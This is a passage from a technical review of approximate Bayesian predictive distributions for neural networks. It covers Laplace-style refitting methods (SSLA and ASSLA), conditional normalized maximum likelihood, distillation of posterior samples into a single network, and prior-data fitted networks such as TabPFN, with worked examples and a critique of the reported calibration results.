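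The proof also needs a stronger assumption than the one Rodemann and colleagues state. They assume that the curvature is above some positive constant in every direction, but it must grow in proportion to n for the weights to move by only 1/n. Such growth is a reasonable assumption for a model with a few well-determined parameters. In a network with more weights than observations, the data leave many directions nearly flat. The curvature in those directions comes only from the prior and does not grow with n.

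### Where the epistemic variance goes

The normal-mean example shows how much the refit matters. The calculations in this part are new and do not come from either paper. With a flat prior and known noise variance, adding a candidate y moves the fitted mean from ȳ to

μ_y = ȳ + (y − ȳ)/(n + 1).

With n = 4, σ = 1, ȳ = 0 and y = 3, the fitted mean moves from 0 to 0.6. This lowers the log-likelihood of the four training points by 4 × 0.6²/2 = 0.72. The candidate is 2.4 from the new mean, so its log-likelihood is 2.4²/2 = 2.88 lower than that of an outcome at the mean. The total reduction is 3.6. Without a refit, the candidate would be 3 from the mean and the reduction would be 4.5. Refitting therefore makes distant outcomes more probable, which widens the distribution.

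For any n and y, the two losses add up to (y − ȳ)²/[2σ²(1 + 1/n)]. The curvature rises from n/σ² to (n + 1)/σ², which gives the correct normalizing constant. Refitting for every candidate therefore gives N(ȳ, σ²(1 + 1/n)), the exact predictive distribution.

Refitting only on the model's own prediction, ȳ, gives a different result. Adding a point at the mean does not move the mean, so the density over y has the shape of N(ȳ, σ²). ASSLA gives the same shape because the curvature does not depend on y. After normalization, both equal the plug-in predictive, which omits the epistemic variance.

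The curvature term contains the information needed to find the correct predictive width. The ratio of the new curvature to the old one is 1 + 1/n, which is also the ratio of the exact predictive variance to the noise variance. But this ratio is the same for every y, so normalizing the density removes it. Before normalization, the formula gives the exact height of the predictive density at the model's own prediction, which is 0.357 for n = 4. A normal density with that height at its center has a variance of 1.25, so the height alone is enough to recover the correct width. The printed algorithm instead treats its result as correct only up to a constant.

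The same holds for any linear regression with known noise. The ratio of determinants is 1 + JΣJᵀ/σ², where J is the row of derivatives and Σ is the posterior covariance from the last section. Refitting for every candidate gives a variance of JΣJᵀ + σ², which is the linearized Laplace formula. Refitting can therefore improve on that formula only if the network is nonlinear in its weights or the noise level is uncertain.

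### Curvature that depends on the outcome

When the noise level is uncertain, the curvature does depend on y. Suppose that the mean is known to be zero but the noise variance is unknown, with a flat prior on its logarithm. Let σ̂² be the average of the squared observations. The exact predictive is then a Student t distribution with n degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal. Refitting for every candidate changes the estimated noise variance to (nσ̂² + y²)/(n + 1) and gives a density proportional to

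(1 + y²/nσ̂²)^(−(n+1)/2),

which is exactly that t distribution. For n = 20, it integrates to 1.0004 before normalization, so here the error in the constant is tiny.

Refitting only on the prediction, y = 0, has the opposite effect. An observation at the mean suggests less noise, so the estimated variance falls to 20/21 of its old value. ASSLA also makes the forecast narrower than the plug-in one, because its formula subtracts half the logarithm of the curvature at the old estimate. That curvature grows with y², so subtracting it lowers the tails. The table shows the normalized variances for n = 20, as multiples of the known or estimated noise variance.

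| Method | Unknown mean, known noise | Known mean, unknown noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact predictive | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| Refit for every candidate | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| Refit only on the model's own prediction | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| No refit (ASSLA) | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Plug-in | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Curvature can also depend on y in a network with known noise, because the exact second derivative includes a term (y − f)H, where H measures how nonlinear the output is in the weights (see the last section). Without this term, which most implementations omit, ASSLA gives the plug-in predictive again.

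Keeping the term mostly shifts the forecast instead of widening it. For example, suppose a network's output is the square of its only weight, the weight posterior is N(1, 0.04), and the noise variance is 0.25. The exact predictive has mean 1.04 and variance 0.41, while ASSLA with the full second derivative has a mean of about 1.02 and a variance of about 0.25. The plug-in mean is 1, so ASSLA corrects some of the error in the mean but hardly any of the error in the variance.

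### Tests with known answers

Rodemann and colleagues first tested SSLA and ASSLA on three models whose predictive distribution has a closed form: a normal mean, a Poisson rate and a linear regression. They report that both methods recover this distribution almost perfectly with 20 to 100,000 observations.

These tests are too easy to show whether the epistemic variance is right. In the normal example, the noise variance is 2 and the prior on the mean is N(4, 1). At n = 20, the exact predictive variance is 2.09, compared with 2 for the plug-in predictive. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.0005 nats, so the plug-in predictive would also have passed, and the difference shrinks as n grows. A test with two or three observations would have been more informative.

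ASSLA became inaccurate at a million observations, which Rodemann and colleagues attribute to rounding. Their code subtracted one very large log-likelihood from another in 32-bit arithmetic, and rounding lost the small difference between them. The error practically disappeared in 64-bit arithmetic. Tierney and Kadane had warned in 1986 of similar trouble when computing variances with very large samples.

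The appendix gives clearer evidence in a linear regression with 50 observations and a noise standard deviation of 0.5. It compares the log density at the predicted value with the log density 1.0 above it. With an almost flat prior, the log density falls by 2.000 for ASSLA and by 1.899 for SSLA. A normal density with only the noise variance would fall by 2.000, while a fall of 1.899 corresponds to a variance 5.3% larger. SSLA could not have produced this difference by refitting only on its own prediction, because that would leave the fitted line unchanged. The code behind these numbers therefore seems to have refitted at the candidate outcome, unlike the printed algorithm.

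Rodemann and colleagues claim that an advantage of SSLA is that users can easily see how the prior affects the forecast, and the same example illustrates this. Reducing the prior variance from a million to 0.01 changed SSLA's log density at the higher point by 0.036 but left ASSLA's unchanged, so this kind of sensitivity analysis needs the refit.

Another experiment fits a sine curve with radial basis functions, which are fixed bumps with adjustable heights. This model is linear in its weights, so one can compute the Laplace predictive exactly. The table shows coverage and average log scores (lower is better).

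| Method | Log score, constant noise | Coverage of 90% intervals | Log score, varying noise | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.316 | 82.0% | 0.420 | 87.0% |
| ASSLA | 0.316 | 82.0% | 0.420 | 87.0% |
| Exact Laplace | 0.307 | 85.5% | 0.413 | 87.5% |
| SSLA | 0.307 | 85.5% | 0.413 | 87.5% |

When refitting matters little, SSLA matches the classical Laplace approximation, but ASSLA matches the plug-in predictive. Rodemann and colleagues instead take these results as confirmation that both methods behave like Laplace in this case. The differences in score are small compared with the variation between runs, but they follow the pattern the algebra predicts.

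### Coverage on simulated data

The main simulation uses a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units each, which predicts the mean and the noise variance. The data follow a sine curve with noise that depends on the input. The table shows the percentage of test outcomes that fall inside intervals of each stated probability. It gives a range where Rodemann and colleagues tried several approximations to the curvature matrix.

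| Method | 95% intervals | 90% intervals | 75% intervals | 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSLA | 88–92 | 84–92 | 76–80 | 56–72 |
| ASSLA | 76 | 68 | 60 | 56 |
| Classical Laplace | 100 | 100 | 92 | 68 |
| Flexible variational inference | 92 | 92 | 80 | 64 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 100 | 100 | 96 | 80 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 88 | 88 | 76 | 68 |

Every figure is a multiple of four, which suggests 25 test points. The standard error would then be about 4 percentage points for a coverage of 95% and 10 points for a coverage of 50%. SSLA's 88% to 92% and classical Laplace's 100% are therefore both compatible with correct 95% intervals, since a calibrated method would cover every point 28% of the time. Classical Laplace's 75% intervals are better evidence that it is too cautious, because a calibrated method's would cover 92% or more of the points only about 3% of the time.

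ASSLA's intervals are clearly too narrow. If they were correct, the chance of covering 76% or less would be about one in 800. Rodemann and colleagues attribute this to the lack of refitting, and recommend SSLA or a more cautious method when refitting would noticeably change the weights. ASSLA's coverage was also the same for all three approximations to the curvature matrix, which is expected if the curvature term hardly varies with y.

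They judge flexible variational inference the best calibrated. But SSLA with a diagonal curvature matrix had exactly the same coverage at all four levels, so this experiment doesn't show which of the two is better calibrated. With a Kronecker-factored matrix, however, SSLA's 50% intervals covered 72% of the outcomes.

### Eight real datasets

For the real data, Rodemann and colleagues used the same kind of network and a last-layer Laplace approximation. They rescaled the outcomes to have mean 0 and variance 1, and took subsamples of 50 from the four larger datasets. Each table cell gives the scores for SSLA, ASSLA and classical Laplace, in that order, and lower is better.

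| Dataset | Coverage of 95% intervals (%) | Coverage of 50% intervals (%) | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 100 / 100 / 100 | 75 / 70 / 95 | 0.45 / 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.19 / 0.18 / 0.28 |
| Liver disorders | 74 / 49 / 91 | 29 / 16 / 43 | 2.74 / 5.94 / 1.68 | 0.79 / 0.85 / 0.73 |
| Concrete strength | 98 / 98 / 100 | 82 / 72 / 98 | 0.43 / 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.19 / 0.18 / 0.28 |
| Wine (alcohol content) | 98 / 94 / 100 | 72 / 62 / 90 | 0.49 / 0.39 / 0.99 | 0.21 / 0.20 / 0.28 |
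| Bike sharing (temperature) | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0.13 / 0.00 / 0.92 | 0.11 / 0.09 / 0.23 |
| Airfoil noise | 98 / 96 / 100 | 88 / 84 / 94 | 0.51 / 0.24 / 0.97 | 0.19 / 0.16 / 0.27 |
| Daily demand | 92 / 92 / 100 | 92 / 83 / 92 | 0.44 / 0.34 / 1.06 | 0.18 / 0.17 / 0.29 |
| Real estate | 98 / 90 / 100 | 80 / 51 / 87 | 0.96 / 0.74 / 1.05 | 0.32 / 0.26 / 0.32 |

ASSLA has the best log score and CRPS on seven of the eight datasets. On concrete and wine, for example, its log score is about 0.6 nats better than classical Laplace's, and its 95% intervals cover 98% and 94% of the outcomes. On daily demand, its intervals cover 92% of the outcomes, which is all but one of the 12 test points, judging by the coverage figures.

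The abstract says that the methods "outperform classical Laplace approximations in predictive calibration". The table supports this, but only against a very weak baseline. On the bike data, classical Laplace scored 0.92 on the log score and 0.23 on the CRPS. A normal forecast with standard deviation 1 would get these scores if its mean were almost exactly right. None of Laplace's other log scores is below 0.92, the lowest possible for such a forecast. The baseline probably used a noise standard deviation of about 1 on every dataset. Since the outcomes also have a standard deviation of 1, its forecasts were about as wide as if it had ignored the inputs.

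If so, the over-coverage comes from the assumed noise level, not the Laplace approximation to the weight posterior. A fairer comparison would use the same learned noise for every method and include the plug-in predictive. The radial-basis experiment did include the plug-in predictive, and in that experiment ASSLA scored slightly worse than exact Laplace.

On the bike data, ASSLA's forecasts were sharper than the others, but its 50% intervals contained every outcome, so they were far too wide. Rodemann and colleagues nevertheless describe the forecasts as calibrated and call the result a strong success. The scores are consistent with standard deviations of about 0.40 for ASSLA and 0.45 for SSLA, with prediction errors much smaller than either.

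The bike data also suggest why ASSLA scored better than SSLA. When the learned noise level is already too high, adding epistemic variance makes the forecast worse, even if the exact posterior predictive would include that variance. On the liver data, where both methods were overconfident, SSLA scored better. ASSLA's advantage on the other seven datasets is therefore not evidence that it approximates the posterior predictive more accurately.

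The clearest failure was on the liver data, where ASSLA's 95% intervals contained only 49% of the outcomes. Refitting helped, but SSLA still covered only 74%. All three methods scored worse than a forecaster who ignored the inputs and always issued N(0, 1), which would get a log score of about 1.42 and a CRPS of about 0.56 if the outcomes were normal. The main problem was probably that the network had learned nothing useful but still made confident predictions. Rodemann and colleagues suggest a more conservative method when the evidence in the data is weak.

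The paper also notes that SSLA can become unstable on larger datasets or when the prior conflicts with the data, and that ASSLA sometimes understates uncertainty where the variance is high. Both methods depend on a reasonable likelihood, so users should also check for changes in the data after training. The abstract describes the methods as computationally efficient, but none of the tables gives timings. The experiments evaluated 20 outcomes near the predicted value to reconstruct each predictive distribution, which can mean 20 refits for a single forecast with SSLA. The tests on real data restricted SSLA to fewer than 500 observations because of the computation it needs.

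### Conditional normalized maximum likelihood

An older idea from data compression also refits the model for every candidate outcome. Zhou and Levine (2020), in *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, define it by

p(y|x,D) ∝ p(y|x,θ_y),

where θ_y is now the maximum-likelihood fit to the training data and the candidate together. The formula needs no prior, and it counts only how well the refitted model explains the candidate. The ratio of Tierney and Kadane also counts how much worse the refitted model explains the training data. In the example with n = 4 and y = 3, conditional normalized maximum likelihood includes the cost of 2.88 but not the 0.72.

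The resulting distribution is wider than the Bayesian one. Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019), in *A New Look at an Old Problem*, derived a closed form for linear regression, which for the normal mean has variance σ²(1 + 1/n)². With n = 4 this is 1.56σ², against 1.25σ² for the exact predictive. Its 95% intervals would therefore contain 97.2% of new outcomes on average. (In their conclusion, Bibas and colleagues say that the variance grows by the normalizing factor, here 1 + 1/n, but by their formula it is the standard deviation that does.)

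The extra width is deliberate, because conditional normalized maximum likelihood minimizes the largest regret over all possible outcomes. Regret is how much worse our log score is than that of a rival forecaster who knows the outcome in advance but has to use a model from the same family, fitted to the training data and that outcome. In the normal-mean example, the regret is log(1 + 1/n) for every y, or 0.22 nats for n = 4. By Aitchison's result, the posterior predictive instead minimizes an average loss. Because the two distributions minimize different quantities, neither approximates the other except with plenty of data.

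The regret also measures how much the data constrain a particular forecast. *Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data* (2018) points out that the regret is zero if the candidate outcome doesn't affect the fit. When Bibas and colleagues fitted polynomials to ten points, the regret was small near the training inputs and grew away from them. This was true even for a polynomial with more coefficients than data points, though they had to add a small penalty on large coefficients to keep the calculation stable.

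With very flexible models, the worst case becomes too pessimistic. A large network can often fit any single label without losing accuracy on the training data. Every candidate then looks equally good, and Zhou and Levine warn that the forecast becomes uniform even where the network could reasonably extrapolate. They therefore add a prior over the weights, which penalizes refits that move the weights too far. SSLA has a related weakness because it refits for every candidate. If the network can fit y without fitting the training data less well, only the prior and the curvature can make y less probable.

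The other obstacle is the computing time that refitting takes. *Deep pNML* (2019) adds the test input to the training set with each possible label in turn and retrains the network. Zhou and Levine measured the time per input for VGG16, a standard image classifier. One pass through the training data took 102 seconds, and each label requires at least one pass. Their own method replaces the training data with a Gaussian approximation to the weight posterior, so each refit involves only the new input. This took 0.37 seconds, versus 0.0013 seconds for an ordinary prediction. They prove that the approximate refit becomes accurate with enough data if the training loss is smooth and convex, a condition that deep networks do not meet.

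On rotated digits and corrupted photographs, the method's confidence matched its accuracy better than Bayesian averaging's did with the same Gaussian posterior, especially when the distortion was severe. On ordinary test images, the method was somewhat underconfident. These experiments cover only classification, where ten classes need ten refits. Regression would require choosing a grid of candidate outcomes and refitting for each, as full conformal prediction does to guarantee coverage. The Gaussian shortcut could speed up SSLA's refits in the same way, but SSLA would then need an approximate weight posterior, which it was designed to avoid.

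## Training a network to output the predictive distribution

Most of the methods so far need a lot of computation for every forecast, such as running thousands of sampled networks or refitting the model for each candidate outcome. One can instead train a network to output the averaged forecast in a single run. Distillation trains such a network for one dataset, while a prior-data fitted network is trained for a range of datasets and takes the dataset as part of its input.

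### Distilling the samples into one network

In distillation, a network called the student learns to reproduce the output of another model, the teacher. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) credits Snelson and Ghahramani with first training compact models of Bayesian predictive distributions in 2005. Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Dark Knowledge*, did the same for neural networks. Their teacher is a large set of networks sampled from the weight posterior, and their student is one network with weights w that outputs a distribution S(y|x,w). The loss at an input x is

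KL(p(y|x,D)‖S(y|x,w)) = −∫ p(θ|D) E[log S(y|x,w)] dθ + constant,

where the expectation is over outcomes y drawn from the network with weights θ. The integral is a plain average over the posterior, so a single sampled network gives an unbiased estimate of it. Each training step moves the sampler to a new θ, computes that network's predictions on a batch of inputs, and adjusts w to bring the student closer to them. The sampled networks never have to be in memory together.

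For regression, the student outputs a mean m and the logarithm of a variance, α. If the teacher's noise variance is σ², the loss for one sampled network is

½[α + e^(−α)((f_θ(x) − m)² + σ²)].

Averaged over the posterior, this is lowest when m equals the mean of f_θ(x) and e^α equals Var[f_θ(x)] + σ². The student therefore learns the sum of the epistemic and aleatoric variances. In the normal-mean example with n = 4, the sampled constants have variance σ²/4, so the best student has variance 1.25σ² and matches the exact predictive distribution.

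A Gaussian student cannot match a predictive distribution with several peaks. Suppose half of the sampled networks predict 1 and the other half predict −1, with a noise variance of 0.25. The best Gaussian student has mean 0 and variance 1.25. Its density at zero is 0.36, more than three times the correct value of 0.11.

In the experiments, the teacher's samples came from gradient descent with added noise. The table compares log scores, where lower is better.

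| Task | Plug-in | Sampled networks | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 2.76 | 2.31 | 2.35 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.061 | 0.042 | 0.050 |

The student kept about 90% of the improvement over the plug-in predictive on the house prices, but less than 60% on the digits. Distillation replaced about 10,000 networks with one on the digits, cutting the computation per forecast by the same factor. It doubled the training time, from 1.6 to 3.2 milliseconds per step.

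The average of many networks can also be a more complicated function than any one of them. On a toy classification problem, Korattikara and colleagues measured how far several predictive distributions were from that of a long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run, using KL divergence. The divergence was 0.246 for the plug-in predictive and 0.031 for a student the same size as the teacher's networks. Adding a second hidden layer to the student reduced it to 0.009, close to the 0.007 for the teacher's samples.

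### The student is only as good as its inputs

The teacher can provide a target at any input, even one with no observed outcome, so one has to choose which inputs to train the student on. For the two-dimensional toy problem, Korattikara and colleagues drew points evenly from a large square around the data. This is impractical in higher dimensions, so for the real datasets they added a little noise to the training inputs. For the digits, the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001 on pixels that range from 0 to about 2, so the student was trained on images almost identical to the training images.

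Far from those inputs, the loss does not constrain the student. In a ReLU network, every output eventually becomes linear along any straight line away from the data. The teacher's epistemic variance then grows with the square of the distance. The student outputs the log variance, so the variance it predicts typically grows or shrinks exponentially with distance. The student can therefore predict a very small variance where the sampled networks' predictions differ most.

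Vadera, Jalain and Marlin (2020), in *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on images of a different kind from the training data. They ranked images by epistemic uncertainty and measured how often an unfamiliar image ranked above a familiar one, where 50% is chance. With a fully connected network trained on digits, and letters as the unfamiliar images, the sampled networks ranked 99% of the pairs correctly and the student 76%. With a convolutional network the figures were 95% and 93%, and on one set of unfamiliar color photographs the student did slightly better than the sampled networks. So the student does not always fail on unfamiliar inputs, but a good score on ordinary test data does not rule out failure.

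Posterior uncertainty also makes distillation harder. *Assessing the Robustness of Bayesian Dark Knowledge to Posterior Uncertainty* (2019) warned that a student with the teacher's architecture may perform worse than the teacher. Vadera and colleagues found a large gap on CIFAR-10, where the log score (lower is better) was 0.67 for the teacher and 0.93 for the student. They also masked parts of digit images with black squares. The gap was largest for moderate masking, because with little masking there is little uncertainty to learn, and with heavy masking the teacher gives every digit about the same probability, which is easy to copy. A larger student helped a lot. With 29% of each image masked, a student with 6.6 times as many parameters improved the log score from 0.47 to 0.30.

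### Distilling other posterior averages

A student of the predictive distribution gives only the total uncertainty. To recover the split into epistemic and aleatoric parts, Vadera and colleagues distill any average of the form

E[g(y,x,θ)],

where the expectation is over the weight posterior. Setting g to p(y|x,θ) gives the predictive distribution again. Setting it to the entropy of each sampled network's forecast gives the average entropy, a measure of aleatoric uncertainty for classification. Subtracting this from the entropy of the averaged forecast leaves the epistemic part. The corresponding choices for regression would be f_θ(x) and its square, since the average square minus the squared average is the epistemic variance.

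Training on one sampled network at a time does not work for every average over the posterior. Vadera and colleagues fit the entropy by minimizing the absolute error, so training this way would teach the student the posterior median instead of the mean. They therefore keep a running average of the entropy for each student input and train on that. This requires storage for every input and a fixed set of inputs instead of freshly perturbed ones. The student's entropy was off by an average of 0.016 nats on the digits and 0.245 on CIFAR-10.

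The averages to distill have to be chosen before training, whereas someone who has kept the sampled networks can compute new ones later. Distillation still requires sampling the weight posterior, and a new dataset requires sampling and distilling again.

### Training on simulated datasets

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, removed the sampler altogether. They trained a network whose input is a whole dataset D together with a new input x, and whose output is a distribution q(y|x,D). The only requirement is that one can simulate datasets from the prior. For a Bayesian neural network, one training step goes as follows:

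1. Draw the weights θ of a small network from the prior.
2. Draw random inputs and compute their outcomes with that network, including any noise.
3. Keep some of the pairs as the dataset D and hide the outcomes of the rest.
4. Predict the hidden outcomes from D, and adjust the large network to lower the average of −log q(y|x,D).

The next step starts from new weights θ and a new dataset. The large network is trained only on datasets and hidden outcomes, not on θ or any posterior distribution.

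To see why this produces the posterior predictive, consider all the simulations that give the same D and the same x. Their weights differ, and by Bayes' rule they are distributed as p(θ|D). The hidden outcomes in these simulations therefore follow p(y|x,D) exactly. The expected loss for this D and x is the expected log score of q for outcomes from p(y|x,D), and it exceeds the lowest possible value by KL(p(y|x,D)‖q(y|x,D)). Averaging over all simulated datasets and inputs gives

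E[−log q(y|x,D)] − E[−log p(y|x,D)] = E[KL(p(y|x,D)‖q(y|x,D))].

The right-hand side is zero only if q is the posterior predictive for almost every dataset the prior can generate. Unlike variational inference, this training directly minimizes the expected loss in log score.

It is impossible to simulate from a flat prior, so here the normal-mean example uses a N(0, 1) prior for μ, with noise variance 1. Each simulation draws a μ, four observations that the network sees, and a fifth that it has to predict. Among the simulations in which the four observations average 1, the fifth follows N(0.8, 1.2). A network that outputs any other distribution for these datasets gets a worse average log score, even though each simulation shows it only one outcome.

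### One forecast and its histogram

After training, the network's weights stay fixed. To forecast from a real dataset, one feeds in the observed pairs and the new input and runs the network once. Müller and colleagues used a transformer, which combines each observed pair with information from all the others. It processes each new input using the observed pairs but not the other new inputs, so it predicts each output separately and does not capture how the outputs vary together. The forecast should not depend on the order of the observed pairs, and it doesn't, because the network receives no information about that order.

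For regression, the network outputs a histogram. It divides the range of outcomes into buckets and assigns a probability to each. The density in a bucket is its probability divided by its width. For example, a bucket from 1.0 to 1.2 with a probability of 0.06 has a density of 0.3, and an outcome in that bucket has a log score of 1.20. Müller and colleagues chose the bucket edges so that outcomes simulated from the prior are equally likely to fall in each bucket. Where the prior allows any real number, they replaced the two end buckets with the tails of normal distributions.

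A histogram can be skewed or have several peaks, so it could represent the forecast with peaks at 1 and −1 that the Gaussian student could not. Predicting a histogram also turns regression into classification, which networks handle well. But the density inside a bucket cannot exceed one divided by the bucket's width. If the noise in a real dataset is much smaller than that width, the forecast will be too wide.

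For a Gaussian process with fixed settings, the exact predictive has a formula, and the network's intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. For two small Bayesian neural networks, Müller and colleagues reported that their trained network matched the log score of variational inference in a thousandth of the time, and that of MCMC in a ten-thousandth. These figures exclude pretraining time. The trained network also scored better than the MCMC reference. By the equation above, nothing can beat the exact predictive on average over the prior, so the reference was not exact and could not be used to measure how close the network was to the exact predictive.

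### Three sources of error

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, compare such a network with a forecaster who knows the true relation between inputs and outcomes. They split the excess log score into three parts:

- Context error is the loss that even the exact posterior predictive suffers because the dataset is finite. It is the unavoidable term in Aitchison's result.
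- Amortization error is the expected KL divergence from the posterior predictive to the network's output. More or better pretraining can reduce only this part.
- Prior error arises when real tasks differ from simulated ones.

In the normal-mean example with the N(0, 1) prior and n = 4, the context error is ½ log 1.2, or 0.091 nats. If the trained network got the mean right but gave a variance of 1.0 instead of 1.2, the amortization error would be 0.009 nats. If every real task had a μ close to 3, even the exact predictive under this prior would lose about 0.22 nats, because it pulls each forecast toward zero. The additional 0.13 nats are prior error, which more pretraining on the same simulator would not remove.

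Prior error can arise because the simulator cannot produce the real relation or produces it only rarely. The error can be negative if real tasks are easier than the average simulated one.

### A comparison with 24 chains per task

To measure the amortization error, Hülskamp and colleagues needed a prior for which MCMC is feasible, so they used networks with four inputs, two hidden layers of 8 or 16 ReLU units, and standard normal weights. The main comparison uses binary classification. For each of 512 tasks per width, they ran 24 chains from separately trained networks and kept 1,000 draws from each, or 24,000 sampled networks per task. The log score hardly improved beyond about 12 chains.

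The chains still scored better than the prior-data fitted network, but the gap was small at every dataset size from 4 to 4,096 and depended on which sizes had been common in pretraining. A network pretrained mostly on small datasets was worse on large ones, and one pretrained evenly on all sizes was worse on small ones.

The average divergence was small, but the errors were larger on a few inputs. With 1,024 or more observations, a tenth of the inputs accounted for over 80% of the total KL divergence. These inputs were near the boundary between the two classes, where the chains also disagreed most. With 4,096 observations, the network's divergence from the pooled chains was 5.5 times that of a single chain, and its forecast lay outside the range of all 24 chains for over a third of the inputs. The network was still almost perfectly calibrated on average. A calibrated forecast can therefore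 differ noticeably from the posterior predictive, just as the climatological forecast in the first section was calibrated but not the best.

The network also got worse at unfamiliar inputs. Hülskamp and colleagues multiplied the inputs by 1.5, 2 and 3, which leaves the correct posterior predictive well defined because the prior on the weights doesn't depend on the inputs. For datasets of 64 or more observations, the gap between the network and MCMC grew with the multiplier. The training loss constrains the network only on the kinds of datasets that occurred in training, just as the distilled student's loss constrains it only on the kinds of inputs it was trained on.

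### The evidence for regression

In an appendix of the same paper, Hülskamp and colleagues repeat the comparison for regression, again with 24 chains per task and datasets of up to 4,096 observations. The networks that generated the data had two hidden layers of 8 units, and the noise level varied widely between tasks. The prior-data fitted network nearly matched the chains on the CRPS but did worse on the log score. Hülskamp and colleagues attribute most of the gap in log score to the form of the network's output.

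Their network predicts 999 quantiles instead of a histogram. The density between two neighboring quantiles is 0.001 divided by the distance between them. If the correct distance is 0.0025, the density should be 0.4. If each quantile is off by 0.0005 toward the other, the density becomes 0.67, and the log score of an outcome between them changes by about half a nat. The CRPS hardly changes, because the quantiles have barely moved.

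The rest of the gap came from tasks with little noise and an intermediate number of observations, where the exact posterior narrows quickly. The prior-data fitted network was slower to identify the right function, so its forecasts were wider. Tasks with a lot of noise showed no gap at any dataset size. On the largest datasets, the network predicted the low-noise tasks better than the chains did, because the equal-weight average of the chains was too spread out. The chains are therefore not an exact reference there, and comparing the network with them cannot show how large its remaining error is.

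This is the best evidence so far that these networks can approximate a Bayesian neural network's predictive distribution in regression, but it covers only small networks with four inputs.

### Averaging several trained networks

Two prior-data fitted networks with the same prior should give the same forecast, since they have the same target. When they disagree, at least one is wrong, and averaging them helps. Suppose they give the observed outcome densities of 0.2 and 0.4. Their log scores are 1.61 and 0.92, with a mean of 1.26, while the averaged density of 0.3 scores 1.20. For any true distribution p and networks q₁ to q_K with average q̄,

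(1/K) Σ KL(p‖q_k) = KL(p‖q̄) + gain,

and the gain is never negative. One can estimate it without knowing the posterior predictive, by comparing log scores on simulated data. The first term on the right is the error that all the networks share, and their agreement says nothing about its size.

Hülskamp and colleagues tested this with TabICLv2, an open prior-data fitted network for tabular data. More pretraining data reduced the average loss at the expected rate, but disagreement between networks leveled off. At larger amounts of data, the share of cases in which two small networks chose different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. On real classification datasets, averaging four or eight networks improved the log score by about 2% to 3%. Averaging eight full-size networks improved it by 0.8%.

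In regression, averaging eight full-size networks lowered the root mean squared error by about 0.9% across 85 datasets. Four networks gave about 85% of that gain. The best single network did slightly better than the average, but one could only identify it afterwards. Root mean squared error measures only point forecasts, so this result does not show whether the predictive distributions improved. Each added network requires one more run per forecast, but even eight runs are far fewer than the thousands that MCMC requires.

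### Will Bayesian prediction be prior-fitted?

Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted*, argue that these networks will take over most applications of Bayesian prediction. One reason is that computing power keeps getting cheaper while the supply of real data in many fields hardly grows, and training on simulated data uses more computation to make up for the shortage of real data. A network can also be pretrained once for everyone who later uses it.

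The other reason to train a network this way is that it allows a wider choice of priors. MCMC and variational inference have to evaluate the probability of the data under given parameters. A prior-data fitted network needs only a program that generates datasets, so the prior can cover networks of different depths and widths as easily as one fixed architecture. TabPFN, the best-known example, generates tables from random causal graphs, taking the values in each column from a node in the graph. Nobody has a practical way to compute the posterior under that prior with MCMC.

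Tests on real data support the claim that such priors predict well. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the latest version of TabPFN ranked first of 53 methods on the CRPS across 101 regression datasets, with an average rank of 2.85. It beat its predecessor on 85 of them, though the median improvement was only 1.3%. Calibration results are more mixed. In *Subsurface schematisation from sparse CPT data using the tabular foundation model TabPFN* (2026), which reconstructs soil layers from a few soundings, TabPFN's 90% intervals contained 89.2% of the values and were narrower than those of a standard Gaussian-process method. But *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026) found that the time-series version of TabPFN often gave intervals that were too narrow. *TabReliBench* (2026) found that the ranking of models on 81 regression datasets sometimes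 depended on the calibration measure.

These scores show that TabPFN's prior suits many real tables. They are not evidence that TabPFN approximates any particular posterior predictive, and it was not trained to approximate that of a Bayesian neural network with a Gaussian prior. Networks like TabPFN can be trained with any simulator, but the priors that make them most useful have no reference posterior predictive to compare with, so one cannot measure the part of the amortization error that all the trained networks share.

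### A prior that is fixed and hard to inspect

A modeller who doubts the prior can change it and rerun the analysis with MCMC or SSLA, but a prior-data fitted network has to be pretrained again because its prior is fixed at pretraining. Pretraining TabPFN's second version took 2,700 hours of processor time. Müller and colleagues suggest giving the network a description of the user's assumptions as an extra input, perhaps even a short program that defines the prior. The network would then need training on many priors, and it would still be limited to the kinds of prior it was trained on.

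It is hard to tell from the simulator's code how much probability it gives to the kind of relation in a particular dataset, and this probability can matter a lot. *SelectPFN* (Luo, 2026) uses a prior-data fitted network to find which inputs affect the outcome. At first, the network detected just 6% of the inputs that matter only in combination with another. Giving such relations explicit weight in the simulator raised the figure to 36%, and a larger network reached 52%.

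Luo also shows that the amount of data needed to detect an input grows in proportion to log(1/ω), where ω is the prior probability of relations that use the input in the right way. Lowering ω from 10% to 0.1% therefore triples the amount of data needed. This increase matters less when data is plentiful, but these networks are mostly meant for small datasets. A low average loss in pretraining also guarantees nothing about any one true relation, because a rare relation contributes almost nothing to the average. Luo proves this for the selection of inputs.

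When a real task lies outside the prior, the theory does not specify what the network should predict. Exact Bayesian inference with the wrong model still converges to the closest relation that model allows as the data grow. A trained network may do better, because networks sometimes generalize beyond their training data, or it may do much worse. Hülskamp and colleagues found that full-size classifiers disagreed about four times as much when a dataset was outside the simulator's range, or when its test data differed systematically from its training data, as when it was inside the range. Disagreement can therefore warn of these problems, but they can also occur without it.

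Müller and colleagues acknowledge these problems and describe others. The computation in a standard transformer grows with the square of the number of observations, and predictions take much longer than with an ordinary fitted model. They expect methods for very large problems, such as language modeling, to remain non-Bayesian.

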